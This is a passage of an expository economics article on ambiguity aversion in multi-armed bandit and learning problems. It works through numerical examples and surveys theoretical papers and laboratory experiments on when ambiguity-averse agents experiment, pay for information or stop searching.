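In the table, the most pessimistic prior in the doctor's set stays the worst one after any result, so she behaves as if she held only that prior. Li shows that this simplification can fail. The multiple-priors index is never higher than the lowest Gittins index that any single prior in the set gives, but it can be lower.

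An example with two opinions about the new treatment shows how this can happen. The first is that it cures exactly half of all patients. The second is that its cure rate is 80 per cent with probability 0.4 and 20 per cent with probability 0.6. A doctor who held either opinion alone, or any weighted average of the two, would start with the new treatment if the old one had a known cure rate below 50 per cent.

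A maxmin doctor who takes both seriously is harder to persuade. For the first patient, the second opinion is the worse one, since it implies a 44 per cent chance of a cure. But if that patient recovers, the second opinion implies a 63.6 per cent chance for the next patient, while the first still implies 50. The first opinion is now the worse one. She therefore plans for a low chance of a cure and also for a cure that would mean nothing. Her break-even rate λ solves

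$$0.44 + 0.44 \times 0.50 + 0.56\,\lambda = 2\lambda,$$

which gives 45.8 per cent. If the old treatment cures 48 per cent, a doctor with either opinion tries the new one, but a doctor with both does not.

An economist who modelled the learner with a single pessimistic prior would therefore overestimate how much she experiments. Li identifies conditions under which this gap disappears in models with one unknown parameter. Roughly, the same prior must remain the worst one as results come in, as it does in the table.

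### When the worst case links the arms

Index rules are convenient because the learner can compute each arm's index without looking at the other arms. Kim and Lim (2016) show in *Robust Multiarmed Bandit Problems* that these rules are no longer optimal for a robust decision maker if nature can change the payoff distributions to minimise her expected total profit. Under nature's worst-case response, the arms are no longer independent.

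Multiplier preferences can illustrate the link. Suppose the new treatment again has an even chance of curing 80 or 20 per cent of patients, a cure counts as 1, and *θ* is 1. The doctor applies the same distrust to every treatment. If *m* is the working model's chance that the first patient recovers, nature lowers it to *q*, where

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{m}{1-m}\; e^{-\Delta/\theta}$$

and Δ is the difference between the total value to her after a cure and after a failure. This difference depends on what she can do after a failure. If another treatment is available with a cure rate of 65 per cent, Δ is 1.03 and she plans as if the first patient had a 26 per cent chance of recovering. If the only other treatment cures 30 per cent, a failure leaves her worse off. Δ rises to 1.34 and the chance she plans for falls to 21 per cent.

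The learner assumes worse odds for the same new treatment when the alternative is worse. If the alternative is also unknown, each result from it changes the odds she assumes for the new treatment. An index calculated for the new treatment alone does not account for this dependence.

Kim and Lim propose a robust version of the Gittins index as a substitute and derive bounds on its performance. In numerical experiments on a webpage design problem, they found that it did better than the classical index when the assumed model was wrong, and that its results varied substantially less. They compared performance rather than the amount of experimentation, but the result is still a reason not to treat every departure from the classical index as a mistake, since that index is optimal only if the learner's model is right.

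### Keeping doubts about each arm separate

Chen and Urgun (2026), in *Schedules and Prioritization*, argue that the link depends on where the modeller puts the ambiguity. If the agent is unsure about the projects as a whole, the worst case can be a joint model that connects otherwise unrelated projects. They think this is often unrealistic, since someone's doubts about a household repair may have nothing to do with her doubts about a work deadline.

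In their model, the agent evaluates each project separately, including any ambiguity about how it will develop. The only link between projects is that they share her time. Under the key axiom, if she considers two ways of starting a project equally good, she still does when the same continuation is added to both. This makes it possible to set a price for her time on each project without distorting how she values the project's uncertain future. The best policy is then to work on the project with the highest index. The result covers multiplier preferences and a version of maxmin.

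This separation is plausible for two unrelated treatments but less so for two drugs that work through the same mechanism, because whatever makes one fail may make the other fail too. A cautious doctor would then have to consider both drugs together, and the index theorem would not apply.

The index of Cohen and Treetanthiploet, who also keep the arms independent, measures an arm by its discounted payoff per discounted period. In terms of payoffs rather than the costs they use, it is

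$$\lambda = \max_{\tau}\,\min_{Q}\; \frac{\mathbb{E}_Q\!\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\tau}\gamma^t x_t\right]}{\mathbb{E}_Q\!\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\tau}\gamma^t\right]}$$

where *x<sub>t</sub>* is the payoff from the arm's *t*-th play, τ a rule for when to stop playing it, and *Q* a probability model in the agent's set. The maximum over stopping rules rewards arms that she can profitably abandon after bad news. The minimum over models penalises ambiguity.

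Either effect can dominate. Cohen and Treetanthiploet report that their method is optimistic in some conditions and pessimistic in others. The two-patient example is similar. There, the middle prior implies a 50 per cent cure rate. The doctor's break-even rate is 53.1 per cent if the probability of the 80 per cent rate lies between 0.45 and 0.55, but only 43.5 per cent if that probability lies between 0.3 and 0.7.

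The index rule is optimal in a weaker sense than usual, because a maxmin agent's ranking of two options can depend on what else she owns or owes. Suppose option A has an expected payoff between 1 and 2, and option B one between 0 and 9. The agent prefers A, since its worst case is 1 rather than 0. Now suppose she must also give up the average of the two options' payoffs. If she chooses A, the worst case is that A pays 1 and B would have paid 9, which leaves her with −4. If she chooses B, the worst case is −1, so she now prefers B, the more ambiguous option.

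Such an obligation would not change how an agent with a single prior ranks the options. Cohen and Treetanthiploet prove that their index rule is optimal up to an endowment, meaning it is the best rule for an agent who also has suitable side payments, each fixed before the payoff it accompanies. An ambiguity-averse agent can therefore prefer either the familiar or the unfamiliar option, depending on what she measures her payoff against.

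### Where learning can end

An agent who keeps learning usually settles into a self-confirming equilibrium, like the agent who always bets on black. Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (*Self-Confirming Equilibrium and Model Uncertainty*, 2015) prove that the set of these equilibria grows as ambiguity aversion increases. An agent who has played one strategy for a long time knows how its payoffs are distributed. The payoffs of the strategies she does not play are still ambiguous, so the more ambiguity-averse she is, the less attractive she finds those strategies.

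Their main example is a game that people play repeatedly, each time with a new opponent from a large population. The first player can take a fixed payment, say 1.25, or enter one of two games of matching pennies, in which both players choose heads or tails. In the low-stakes game, she gets 2 if the choices match and 1 if they do not. In the high-stakes game, she gets 4 if they match and 0 if they do not. If the opponents split evenly between heads and tails, the low-stakes game pays her 1.5 on average and the high-stakes game pays 2.

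An ambiguity-neutral player can settle only in the high-stakes game. Whatever share of opponents she expects to choose heads, one of her two choices should match at least half the time, so the game is worth at least 2 to her.

An ambiguity-averse player may value the options differently. Suppose she thinks her opponents in an untried game are equally likely to all choose heads or all choose tails. The table gives the value of each option to an ambiguity-neutral player, a player with the square-root φ, and a maxmin player.

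| Option | Neutral | Square-root φ | Maxmin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed payment | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Low-stakes game, untried | 1.50 | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| Low-stakes game, after long play | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| High-stakes game, untried | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The player with the square-root curve can settle on the low-stakes game, because she knows it pays 1.5 and values the high-stakes game at only 1 until she tries it. The maxmin player can also settle on the low-stakes game, or take the fixed payment forever.

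This argument assumes that the player does not toss a coin. If she chose heads or tails at random in the high-stakes game, she would match half the time whatever her opponents did, so her expected payoff would be exactly 2, with no ambiguity. Ambiguity aversion keeps her out of the game only if she cannot use a coin or does not see it as a hedge.

The theorem covers which resting points are possible, but not how likely an agent is to reach any of them. Battigalli and colleagues conclude in their later paper that more ambiguity aversion makes long-run behaviour harder to predict.

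### One ambiguous action or several

Ambiguity aversion does not enlarge the set of resting points if only one action is ambiguous (Proposition 8 of the 2019 paper), because a pessimistic belief can also keep an ambiguity-neutral agent away from that action. With several ambiguous actions, a neutral agent may be unable to be pessimistic about all of them at once.

Suppose an urn holds 30 black balls and 70 yellow or green ones, and the agent may bet on any colour but learns only whether she won. A neutral agent must give at least one of yellow and green a chance of 35 per cent or more, so she cannot settle on black. An averse agent with the square-root φ can settle on black if she thinks the 70 balls are equally likely to be all yellow or all green, because a bet on either colour is then worth 17.5 per cent of the prize to her, compared with 30 per cent for black. As long as she bets on black,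 nothing she sees contradicts that belief.

Without the option to bet on green, the neutral agent could also settle on black if she believed that most of the 70 balls were green.

Battigalli and colleagues compare this limit of one ambiguous action with a condition in Kenneth Arrow's classic result about investment. Arrow showed that more risk-averse investors put less money into a risky asset, but his proof required that there be only one such asset.

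### A central bank that doubts its models

Some decision makers, such as central banks, have no safe arm. *Benefits from U.S. Monetary Policy Experimentation* (Cogley, Colacito and Sargent, 2005) studies a central bank with two models of inflation and unemployment. In the first, which the paper associates with Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow, the bank can reduce unemployment by planning more inflation. In the second, associated with Robert Lucas, only unplanned inflation affects unemployment.

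Leaving the random shocks to unemployment out of the notation, Cogley and colleagues write the two models as

$$U_t = U_1 + A_1 U_{t-1} + B_1 \pi_t \qquad\text{and}\qquad U_t = U_2 + A_2 U_{t-1} + B_2(\pi_t - v_{t-1})$$

where *U* is unemployment, π inflation, and *v* the inflation that the bank planned. Actual inflation is planned inflation plus a random shock. In the second model, planned inflation cancels out, and only the shock is left to affect unemployment. The bank wants to keep both unemployment and planned inflation low, and it updates the probabilities of the two models by Bayes' rule. If the second model is true, planning inflation is pure cost. But it is also an experiment, because the models disagree about its effect.

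To measure what deliberate experiments are worth, Cogley and colleagues solved the problem twice. One version of the bank takes into account what it will learn from its policies. The other updates its beliefs as data come in, but ignores future learning when it chooses a policy. With models calibrated to US data up to the early 1960s, the outcomes were similar. Cogley and colleagues explain that the economy's random shocks were large enough for the bank to learn most of what it needed without experimenting on purpose.

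Cogley, Colacito and colleagues (2008), in *Robustness and U.S. Monetary Experimentation*, then made the bank distrust its models. It fears that both models are misspecified and that its prior over them is wrong. They found that these two fears affect the bank's decision rule differently. The theorems about safe arms do not predict which way either fear should push the bank, because the two models can disagree about unemployment whatever inflation it plans. A bank that trusted its models gained little from deliberate experiments, so if those models were in fact right, a distrustful bank would lose little by not experimenting deliberately.

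The treatment example shows how distrust of a prior can differ from distrust of the models themselves. If the doctor trusts the two possible cure rates of 80 and 20 per cent, but fears that the probability of the higher one is 0.4 instead of 0.5, her break-even rate for the old treatment with two patients falls from 56 to 50 per cent. If she instead trusts the even prior, but fears that both cure rates are six percentage points lower, the break-even rate falls almost as much, to 50.2 per cent.

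With many patients, the two kinds of distrust can lead to different choices. Suppose the old treatment is known to cure 76 per cent. A doctor who distrusts only her prior, and who cares about future patients almost as much as the current one, will try the new treatment, because enough cures would convince her that its rate is 80 per cent. A doctor who distrusts the cure rates will never try it, because she would plan for a rate of only 74 per cent even if she were certain that the better model was right. Her distrust does not fade with evidence, just as Pourbabaee's agent never learns to trust the noise.

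## Theory of learning without taking the gamble

In the theorems about safe arms, the doctor can learn about the new treatment only by giving it to a patient, so she has to accept the ambiguity before she can remove it. This is why disliking ambiguity can discourage her from experimenting, even though one might expect it to make her work harder than others to remove the ambiguity. In practice, people often have other ways to learn. A hospital can wait for the results of someone else's trial, and a company can pay for tests before it decides whether to launch a drug.

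### Paying to be told

Anderson's (2001) doctoral thesis, *Behavioral Models of Strategies in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems*, considered both learning by playing an arm and learning by being told its true average. In his model, an ambiguity-averse agent has a lower index for an unknown arm than a neutral agent does, but would pay more to be told the arm's true average (Theorem 2). Anderson described ambiguity aversion as a distaste for variance in the distribution from which the arms' averages are drawn. Being told the true average removes that variance at once, while playing the arm exposes the agent to it.

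The two-patient example shows both effects if the old treatment cures 53 per cent of patients rather than 55. The new treatment still cures either 80 or 20 per cent, with equal probability, and the averse doctor has the square-root φ. The table gives the value, in cures, that each doctor assigns to each course of action.

| | Neutral doctor | Averse doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Old treatment for both patients | 1.060 | 1.060 |
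| New treatment first, then whichever looks better | 1.105 | 1.047 |
| Hearing the new treatment's cure rate at the start | 1.330 | 1.316 |
| Gain from hearing it | 0.225 | 0.256 |

Only the ambiguity-neutral doctor tries the new treatment, but the ambiguity-averse doctor has more to gain from being told its cure rate.

The news is worth more to the averse doctor because she is worse off without it, not because she makes better use of it. Before she hears it, she faces a cure rate of 80 per cent under one model and 53 per cent under the other, and she values that prospect slightly less than the neutral doctor does. The neutral doctor can also learn something by trying the new treatment, which the averse doctor is unwilling to do.

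The ranking can reverse. With one patient and an old treatment that cures 55 per cent, both doctors would use the old treatment without the news. The news is then worth 0.125 of a cure to the neutral doctor and 0.119 to the averse one. In both examples it is worth nothing to a maxmin doctor. Under her worst model, she learns that the new treatment cures 20 per cent and uses the old one, as she would have without the news. Moderate ambiguity aversion can therefore raise the demand for information, but extreme aversion can eliminate it.

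The demand also depends on what else the agent can choose. In *Costly learning under ambiguity*, Ozbek (2025) describes an urn with two balls, each black or white. A person bets on a colour to win 100 dollars. For a fee, she may first draw a ball, look at it and put it back. She believes there is a one-quarter chance that both balls are black, a one-quarter chance that both are white, and a one-half chance that there is one of each.

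With the square-root curve, a bet without looking is worth 36 dollars to her. If she looks first and bets on the colour she saw, she wins for certain when the balls match and half the time when they do not. This bet is worth 73 dollars to her, so looking adds about 36. For an ambiguity-neutral person, looking adds only 25, because it raises the expected payoff from 50 to 75.

Ozbek then adds a third bet, which pays 100 dollars on the toss of a coin, whatever the colour of the ball. The neutral person gains nothing from this bet. The averse person values it at 50 dollars because its odds are known, so she now gains only 23 dollars from looking. That is less than the neutral person gains, and at some fees the averse person looks only if there is no coin toss. The known urn in Ellsberg's experiment and the old treatment in the hospital similarly let people avoid ambiguity without learning anything.

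### Watching before betting

Epstein and Ji (2019), in *Optimal Learning under Robustness and Time-Consistency*, let an agent watch a noisy signal for as long as she likes before she bets on one of two urns. Half of the balls in the known urn are red and the rest blue. In the unknown urn, the share of red balls is either ½ + α or ½ − α. The agent gives the red-rich composition a probability between (1 − ε)/2 and (1 + ε)/2 and judges everything by the worst case, so a larger ε means more ambiguity. The signal up to time *t* is

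$$Z_t = \theta t + \sigma B_t$$

where θ is α if the urn is rich in red and −α if it is rich in blue, and σ*B<sub>t</sub>* is random noise. Watching costs *c* per unit of time. When she stops, she places a single bet, which pays 1 if she wins and 0 otherwise.

The solution uses the function

$$l(r) = 2\log\frac{r}{1-r} - \frac{1}{r} + \frac{1}{1-r}$$

and a critical probability r̂ defined by *l*(r̂) = 2α³/(*c*σ²). If (1 + ε)/2 is at least r̂, the agent does not watch at all and bets on the known urn. Otherwise, she watches until *Z* reaches z̄, when she bets on red from the unknown urn, or −z̄, when she bets on blue:

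$$\bar z = \frac{\sigma^2}{2\alpha}\left[\log\frac{1+\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon} + \log\frac{\bar r}{1-\bar r}\right], \qquad l(\bar r) + l\!\left(\tfrac{1+\varepsilon}{2}\right) = \frac{4\alpha^3}{c\sigma^2}$$

The first logarithm measures the evidence she needs to raise her most sceptical prior to even odds. The second measures the further evidence she needs to raise it to r̄, where she is confident enough to bet. As ε grows, the first term rises by more than the second falls, so she watches longer.

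The table applies these formulas to an urn with α = 1/8, σ = 1 and a watching cost of 0.001. The average times hold if one of the two compositions is the true one.

| ε | Probability of the red-rich urn | Average time watching | Chance of betting on the likelier colour | Value of being able to watch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 33.3 | 83% | 0.049 |
| 0.20 | 40–60% | 38.8 | 85% | 0.030 |
| 0.40 | 30–70% | 42.0 | 86% | 0.004 |
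| 0.43 | 28.5–71.5% | 0 | – | 0 |

An agent with ε = 0.4 watches about a quarter longer than an ambiguity-neutral agent and picks the likelier colour more often, but she values the opportunity to watch less than a tenth as much. Once ε is just above 0.426, she rejects the opportunity altogether. This does not require extreme aversion, since at the cutoff she treats an immediate bet on the unknown urn as having a 44.7 per cent chance of winning.

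In Epstein and Ji's own example, watching costs ten times as much. Average watching time rises by less than 1 per cent as ambiguity grows, then drops to zero once ε reaches 0.049. At ε = 0.05, the agent treats an immediate bet on the unknown urn as having a 49.4 per cent chance of winning. (The paper gives 48.75 per cent, which does not follow from its payoffs.) At this cost, even slight ambiguity aversion prevents learning.

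An agent who starts watching never goes back to the known urn. She is certain that the unknown urn is biased one way or the other, so from a signal near zero she infers only that noise has hidden the bias. That leaves her where she began, so if watching was worthwhile at the start, it still is. Epstein and Ji conjecture that she might return to the known urn if she also thought the unknown one could be evenly mixed.

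### A worst case that follows the evidence

Prior-by-prior updating can lead the agent to change her plans. To prevent this, Epstein and Ji enlarge the set of probability laws she considers to include laws that combine the forecasts of different priors at different moments. The agent can then foresee every later worst case when she makes her plan, so she has no reason to change it.

Her worst-case law uses the prior least favourable to whichever colour the signal currently points to, red or blue, to set the probabilities for the next piece of signal. Clear signals are less likely under this law than under any single prior.

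As a result, she can reject information that every neutral agent with a prior in her range would want. In the table's example, a neutral agent watches if her probability for the red-rich urn is between 17 and 83 per cent. With ε = 0.45, all the averse agent's priors lie between 27.5 and 72.5 per cent, but she does not watch. Epstein and Ji show that the same can happen when an ambiguity-averse statistician tests two hypotheses and both kinds of error carry the same loss. The statistician should stop and accept a hypothesis if every neutral colleague with a prior in the statistician's range would do so, but may also stop when all of them would continue.

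### A search that lasts too long

In *Prolonged Learning and Hasty Stopping*, Auster, Che and Mierendorff (2022) study a similar decision but do not alter the set of priors. Their agent updates prior by prior and takes into account that her preferences will shift.

In one of their examples, the head of a biotech company wants to find out whether a drug works. Suppose that conclusive evidence arrives after a year on average if the drug works, and never arrives if it does not. Launching a drug that works or shelving one that does not is worth 1, and either mistake is worth 0. Each year of testing costs 0.1.

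A neutral executive becomes more doubtful as time passes without evidence, and she shelves the drug when the probability that it works falls to 10 per cent. At that point, the cost of testing equals its expected benefit, because testing costs 0.1 per year and prevents a mistake that would cost 1 at a rate of 0.1 per year. If she starts at 50 per cent, she gives up after 2.2 years.

An ambiguity-averse executive might put the initial probability that the drug works between 50 and 70 per cent. At first, the worst case is that the drug does not work and the testing is wasted, so she uses the 50 per cent figure and would like to stop after 2.2 years. By then, her range has fallen to between 10 and 21 per cent. But now that she is about to shelve the drug, the worst case is that it works, so she uses the 21 per cent figure and keeps testing until the top of her range reaches 10 per cent, after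 3.0 years. To an outsider, this could look like the sunk-cost fallacy, the tendency to continue a project because one has already invested in it.

In this example, she foresees the delay and accepts it, but a wider range makes the delay harder to accept. If her starting range is 50 to 90 per cent, she again thinks at first that 2.2 years would be right, but once the worst case has switched, she will want to continue for 4.4 years. Auster and colleagues show that in that case she may stop early to protect herself from her later indecision.

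She does this at random. For the first year she tests without interruption. From then until 2.3 years, she may give up at any moment, at a rate that declines from 0.26 to 0.21 per year. If no evidence arrives, she has a 26 per cent chance of giving up during this period, and if she doesn't, she continues until 4.4 years. No neutral executive with a prior in her range would give up before 2.2 years.

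Random stopping hedges against two mistakes, continuing to test a drug that does not work and giving up on one that does. At the right stopping rate, the agent's expected payoff is the same whether or not the drug works. This helps only if she treats the worst case as fixed before chance decides whether she stops. Without randomisation, an agent who faces enough ambiguity may stop at one particular moment, although she would continue just before and just after it.

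More ambiguity therefore makes the earliest possible stopping time earlier and the latest later. At the extreme, the executive's range runs from 0 to 100 per cent, and fruitless testing never narrows it. In that case, she gives up at a constant rate of 0.32 per year. A naive executive, who does not foresee that her preferences will shift, always searches too long by her original standard.

### Consistent and inconsistent learners

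Epstein and Ji's agent does not need to restrain her later self, so she never stops at random. When ambiguity is wide, she does not start learning. The agent in Auster and colleagues' model may start, and may then learn either more or less than an ambiguity-neutral agent.

The two papers also have different aims. Epstein and Ji want to advise decision makers, and they see no point in recommending a criterion under which someone has to act strategically against her own future selves. Auster and colleagues want to explain behaviour, in particular how the same person can be both indecisive and hasty.

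Part of the difference comes from the type of evidence. When Auster and colleagues replace the single conclusive result with a gradual, noisy signal, an agent who faces little ambiguity stops before the last of the neutral agents in her range would, as Epstein and Ji's agent does. She expects to search too long if the signal later reverses, so continuing is less attractive now. But she searches too long near the point of decision, and with enough ambiguity she still stops at random.

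*The Price of Relearning* (Yanç, 2026) analyses a related inconsistency in systems that rebuild their whole set of probability models as data arrive. Rebuilding the set can change the standard for judging a plan, whereas ordinary updating keeps the standard and adds information. Yanç calls the resulting loss of welfare the price of relearning and describes a way to rebuild the set that avoids the inconsistency.

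### News that adds ambiguity

Epstein and Ji's agent knows how her signal is related to the truth, so being able to observe it cannot make her worse off. If she did not know how reliable the signal was, even free information could make her worse off.

Shishkin and Ortoleva (2019), in *Ambiguous Information and Dilation*, consider a bet that pays 20 dollars if the agent guesses the colour of a ball from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls. Before she guesses, a computer displays a colour. A draw from a bag with an unknown mix of chips determines whether it displays the true colour or the other one.

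Suppose she thinks the chance that the message is true is between 20 and 80 per cent. Before the message, the bet is worth 10 dollars to her. After either message, "red" or "black", the probability of each colour ranges from 20 to 80 per cent, so a maxmin agent values a bet on either colour at 4 dollars. She would therefore pay up to 6 dollars not to see the message, a prediction that Shishkin and Ortoleva later tested in the laboratory.

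Statisticians call this widening of the range *dilation*. If she decided in advance to bet on red whatever the computer displayed, she would win half the time under every prior, because any prior that makes red less likely after one message makes it more likely after the other. Once she has seen a message, the other case can no longer offset the one she is in, so she can't remove the ambiguity by ignoring the message. The holder of the "black or yellow" ticket lost the hedge in the same way.

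Shishkin and Ortoleva prove that, if the agent updates prior by prior, this happens after every message whenever the urn's odds are known and the message's reliability is ambiguous. Under Hanany and Klibanoff's updating rule, she carries out the plan that was best before the message arrived, so she can ignore the message.

If the urn itself is ambiguous, a message can either reduce or increase the ambiguity. Suppose there are two extreme possibilities: red has a 20 per cent chance and the message is right 80 per cent of the time, or red has an 80 per cent chance and the message is right 20 per cent of the time. After the message "red", the chance of red is 50 per cent under both possibilities, so the ambiguity is gone. Shishkin and Ortoleva give this as a case of contraction, the opposite of dilation. After the message "black", however, the chance of red is 6 per cent under one possibility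 and 94 per cent under the other, a wider range than the original 20 to 80 per cent.

Free information is therefore not always a good substitute for experimentation. A maxmin doctor might prefer not to read a trial report if she could not judge the honesty of its source. She can interpret her own patients' results because she knows how likely a cure is at each possible cure rate. If there are two possible rates, either a cure or a failure may widen the range of probabilities she gives to the better rate, but not both. The expert in Pourbabaee's model also cannot cause dilation, in which every possible result widens the range, because the agent trusts the distribution of the expert's errors.

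### Searching for a prize

Sometimes an agent can look for a good option for a known fee, without committing to it. Auster and Che (2025), in *Pandora's Box Reopened*, study a searcher who may pay to open boxes one at a time. Each box contains a prize or nothing, and she doesn't know how likely the prizes are or how the boxes' contents are related.

A maxmin searcher never opens a box, however small the fee or large the prize, because in her worst case all the boxes are empty and she would lose the fee. Like the maxmin doctor who would pay nothing to hear the cure rate, she rejects information even when getting it involves no ambiguous gamble.

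Auster and Che therefore use a different criterion, *minmax regret*. The searcher compares each plan's payoff with what she would have earned if she had known the contents of every box, and chooses the plan whose largest possible shortfall is smallest. Failing to open a box that holds a prize now counts as a loss.

Suppose the prize is worth 10 and the fee is 1. With a single box, she would regret losing the fee if she opened it and it was empty, and would regret missing a gain of 9 if she left it closed and it held the prize. She minimises the larger of the two expected regrets by opening the box with a probability of 90 per cent, which makes her expected regret 0.9 whether or not the box holds the prize. She knows as little as the maxmin searcher and also plans for the worst case, and differs only in what she counts as a loss.

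Regret can also discourage search. For any plan, one of the worst cases has at most one prize among all the boxes, so with many boxes she worries about looking in the wrong places. If all the boxes have the same fee, the probability that she starts searching falls from 90 per cent with one box to 75 per cent with five and 62 per cent with ten. With twenty or more, she does not search at all. Even if she knew that one of twenty boxes held the prize, she would have to pay 10.5 in fees on average to find it.

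An ambiguity-neutral searcher could ignore the extra boxes, so they would never make her less willing to begin. The number of boxes matters less to the regret-minimising searcher if some are clearly cheaper to open than others, because she then has a place to start. Auster and Che suggest that online shops could encourage customers to search by recommending which products to look at first.

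## Laboratory experiments with people

In theory, an ambiguity-averse learner plays an unknown arm less than an ambiguity-neutral learner does, but may pay more to be told how good it is. Experimenters have tested both predictions, mostly on students who bet small sums on coloured balls or chips. Many of the participants experiment too little. The reason is harder to establish, because people who don't notice that a choice will teach them something also stay with what they know.

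### Low indices and high prices

Anderson's 2001 thesis includes three bandit experiments. In the first, people chose repeatedly among arms whose average payoffs were unknown. They gave some weight to learning but experimented less than was optimal. Trying an arm was free, and payoffs varied equally around every arm's average, so neither search costs nor a dislike of that variation could be the main reason people experimented too little.

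In the second experiment, people stated the Gittins index of an arm instead of just choosing. Anderson used their answers to test hyperbolic discounting, a form of impatience in which people give the current payoff extra weight over all later ones. The theory assumes that this extra weight stays constant, but the answers implied that it changed over time.

The third experiment dealt with ambiguity aversion. In the version Anderson published in 2012, people faced six two-armed bandits and stated both an index and the price they would pay to learn an arm's true average. Each arm either paid or did not, with a probability the computer had set at random, according to the University of Rhode Island's *Experimental Economics Application*, which has demonstrations of the tasks. The indices were significantly lower than optimal and the prices significantly higher.

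This combination matters because other explanations for too little experimentation tend to predict that both numbers will be lower. The table shows this for the two-patient example, in which the old treatment cures 53 per cent of patients.

| Doctor | Old cure rate above which she won't try the new treatment | Gain from hearing the new treatment's cure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 56% | 0.225 |
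| Neutral but impatient (discount factor 0.5) | 54% | 0.195 |
| Neutral but pessimistic (probability of the 80 per cent rate is 0.4) | 50% | 0.216 |
| Ambiguity-averse (square-root φ) | 52% | 0.256 |

The impatient doctor gains less from the news because she cares less about the second patient. The pessimistic doctor also gains less, because she expects the news to be bad. Only the averse doctor has both a lower index than the neutral doctor and more to gain from the news.

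Risk aversion is harder to rule out this way. It lowers the sure payment a person considers as good as an uncertain arm, but it could raise or lower the price she would pay for information, since information can make her payoffs less variable. Anderson concludes that the combined results do not fit risk aversion, hyperbolic discounting, or a standard model of random mistakes.

Anderson found that people's errors depended on how long the bandit lasted, but not on small changes in the mean and variance of the arms' averages. This counts against ambiguity aversion as the cause of these errors, because it should produce larger errors for arms whose averages are more uncertain. In the treatment example, the averse doctor's break-even rate is 0.4 percentage points below the neutral doctor's if the new treatment's possible cure rates are 40 and 60 per cent, 4 points below if they are 20 and 80,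 and nearly 8 points below if they are 10 and 90.

The changes may have been too small to matter. But an error that depends only on the problem's length could also come from a mental shortcut, since longer problems are harder to work out. Anderson's thesis names both such shortcuts and ambiguity aversion as likely causes.

### Betting twice on the same bag

In *Shunning uncertainty*, Trautmann and Zeckhauser (2013) tested whether people foresee learning at all. Ninety-nine students at Tilburg University could bet on the colour of a chip drawn from one of two bags. Each student put five red and five black chips into the first bag and then, blindfolded, filled the second with ten chips from a box that held 50 of each colour. A correct guess won €10.

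One group bet once. The others chose a bag and bet on it twice, putting the first chip back before drawing again. The known bag gives an even chance each time, but with the unknown bag, the first chip helps predict the second. If the first is red, there is one chance in ten of drawing the same chip again, and any other chip is red with a probability of 49/99. A second bet on red therefore wins with a probability of 0.1 + 0.9 × 49/99, or 54.5 per cent. Two bets on the unknown bag are worth €10.45 on average, against €10 for the known bag. In another version, each bag held only four chips, so the first chip was more informative and the unknown bag was worth €11.20.

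Two follow-up experiments made the value of learning easier to see. In one, 47 students drew a chip from each bag before they chose a bag for a single bet. In the other, 32 students could bet twice on a bag with one red and one black marble, or twice on a bag with two marbles that were either both red or both black. One draw from the second bag reveals the colour of both marbles, so the second bet on that bag is certain to win. The same students then did the two-bet task with four chips.

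| Task | Extra expected payoff from the unknown bag | Students who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| One bet, ten chips | none | 23% |
| Two bets, ten chips | 4.5% | 39% |
| Two bets, four chips | 12% | 29% |
| One bet after a free draw, ten chips | 9% | 36% |
| Two bets, two marbles of one colour | 50% | 75% |
| Two bets, four chips, after the marble task | 12% | 31% |

A student who disliked the unknown bag but understood learning should have been more willing to choose it when there was more to learn. Learning was worth more than twice as much with four chips as with ten, but a smaller share of students chose the unknown bag. (Chance could easily have produced the difference between the two groups.)

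Moderate ambiguity aversion would not justify these refusals. With the square-root φ, two bets on the unknown bag are worth €10.31 if it holds ten chips and €10.63 if it holds four. Even a maxmin student could protect herself by tossing a coin to pick the colour for her first bet, then betting on the colour she has just seen. She wins the first bet half the time whatever the bag contains. She wins the second with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², where *p* is the share of red chips, and this is at least one half. With this plan, the unknown bag is at least as good as the known one for every possible mix of chips. Students who refused the unknown bag either did not see the plan or disliked the bag for reasons unrelated to how often they would win.

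In *A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox*, Jabarian and Lazarus (2022) found that 55 per cent of a representative sample of 708 Americans preferred a bet with known odds to an ambiguous bet that always gave them a larger chance of winning. They conclude that misunderstanding was not the main reason and that no existing model of ambiguity aversion allows for this choice. People with this preference would avoid an unknown arm even if the theory said that an ambiguity-averse learner should try it.

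### Failing to see what a choice will teach

Trautmann and Zeckhauser instead favour the explanation that people overlook the chance to learn. They have often asked audiences to imagine that they will be commuting for years. Their usual route takes 30 minutes on average, and another route, which they have tried three times, took 28, 31 and 34 minutes. When asked whether they should try the second route a few more times, few people saw any advantage in gathering more information about it.

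In the first set of two-bet tasks, nine of the 23 students who chose the unknown bag then made a second bet that went against the evidence. They either switched away from a colour that had just won or stayed with one that had just lost. This is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a colour which has not come up is due.

Understanding one task did not help much with the next. The 24 students who chose the bag with two marbles of one colour had apparently realised that the first draw would help them with the second bet. But 15 of them went on to choose the known bag in the four-chip task.

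Failure to learn explains only part of the reluctance, because some students learned from the free draw and were still averse to what remained unknown. After the draw, 35 of the 47 students correctly judged that the unknown bag probably held more chips of the colour they had drawn, but 23 of those 35 still preferred the known bag. Some explained that the known bag was sure to contain five red chips, whereas they had seen only one red chip from the other. This is close to maxmin reasoning, because it counts only the chips that are certain to be there.

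In a further task, students picked one colour and won only if they drew it twice, so they could not use the result of the first draw. The unknown bag gave a 27 per cent chance of winning and the known bag 25 per cent, because two draws of the same colour are more likely from an unbalanced bag. Only 12 of 32 students chose the unknown bag.

It is also debatable whether the unknown bag was ambiguous. The students knew what was in the box, so they could in principle have calculated the probability of each possible mix. Under the smooth formula, dislike of such a two-stage lottery counts as ambiguity aversion, but economists who reserve the term for unknown probabilities would disagree.

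One advantage of the procedure is that nobody knew what was in the ambiguous bag. Chen points out in *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference?* that in an Ellsberg experiment someone else usually knows what is in the urn, so people may refuse to bet because they do not want to be the less informed party. When Chen removed this asymmetry, people preferred the ambiguous bet. But 77 per cent of Trautmann and Zeckhauser's students, who also faced no such asymmetry, chose the known bag for a single bet.

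### Paying for a sample or for practice

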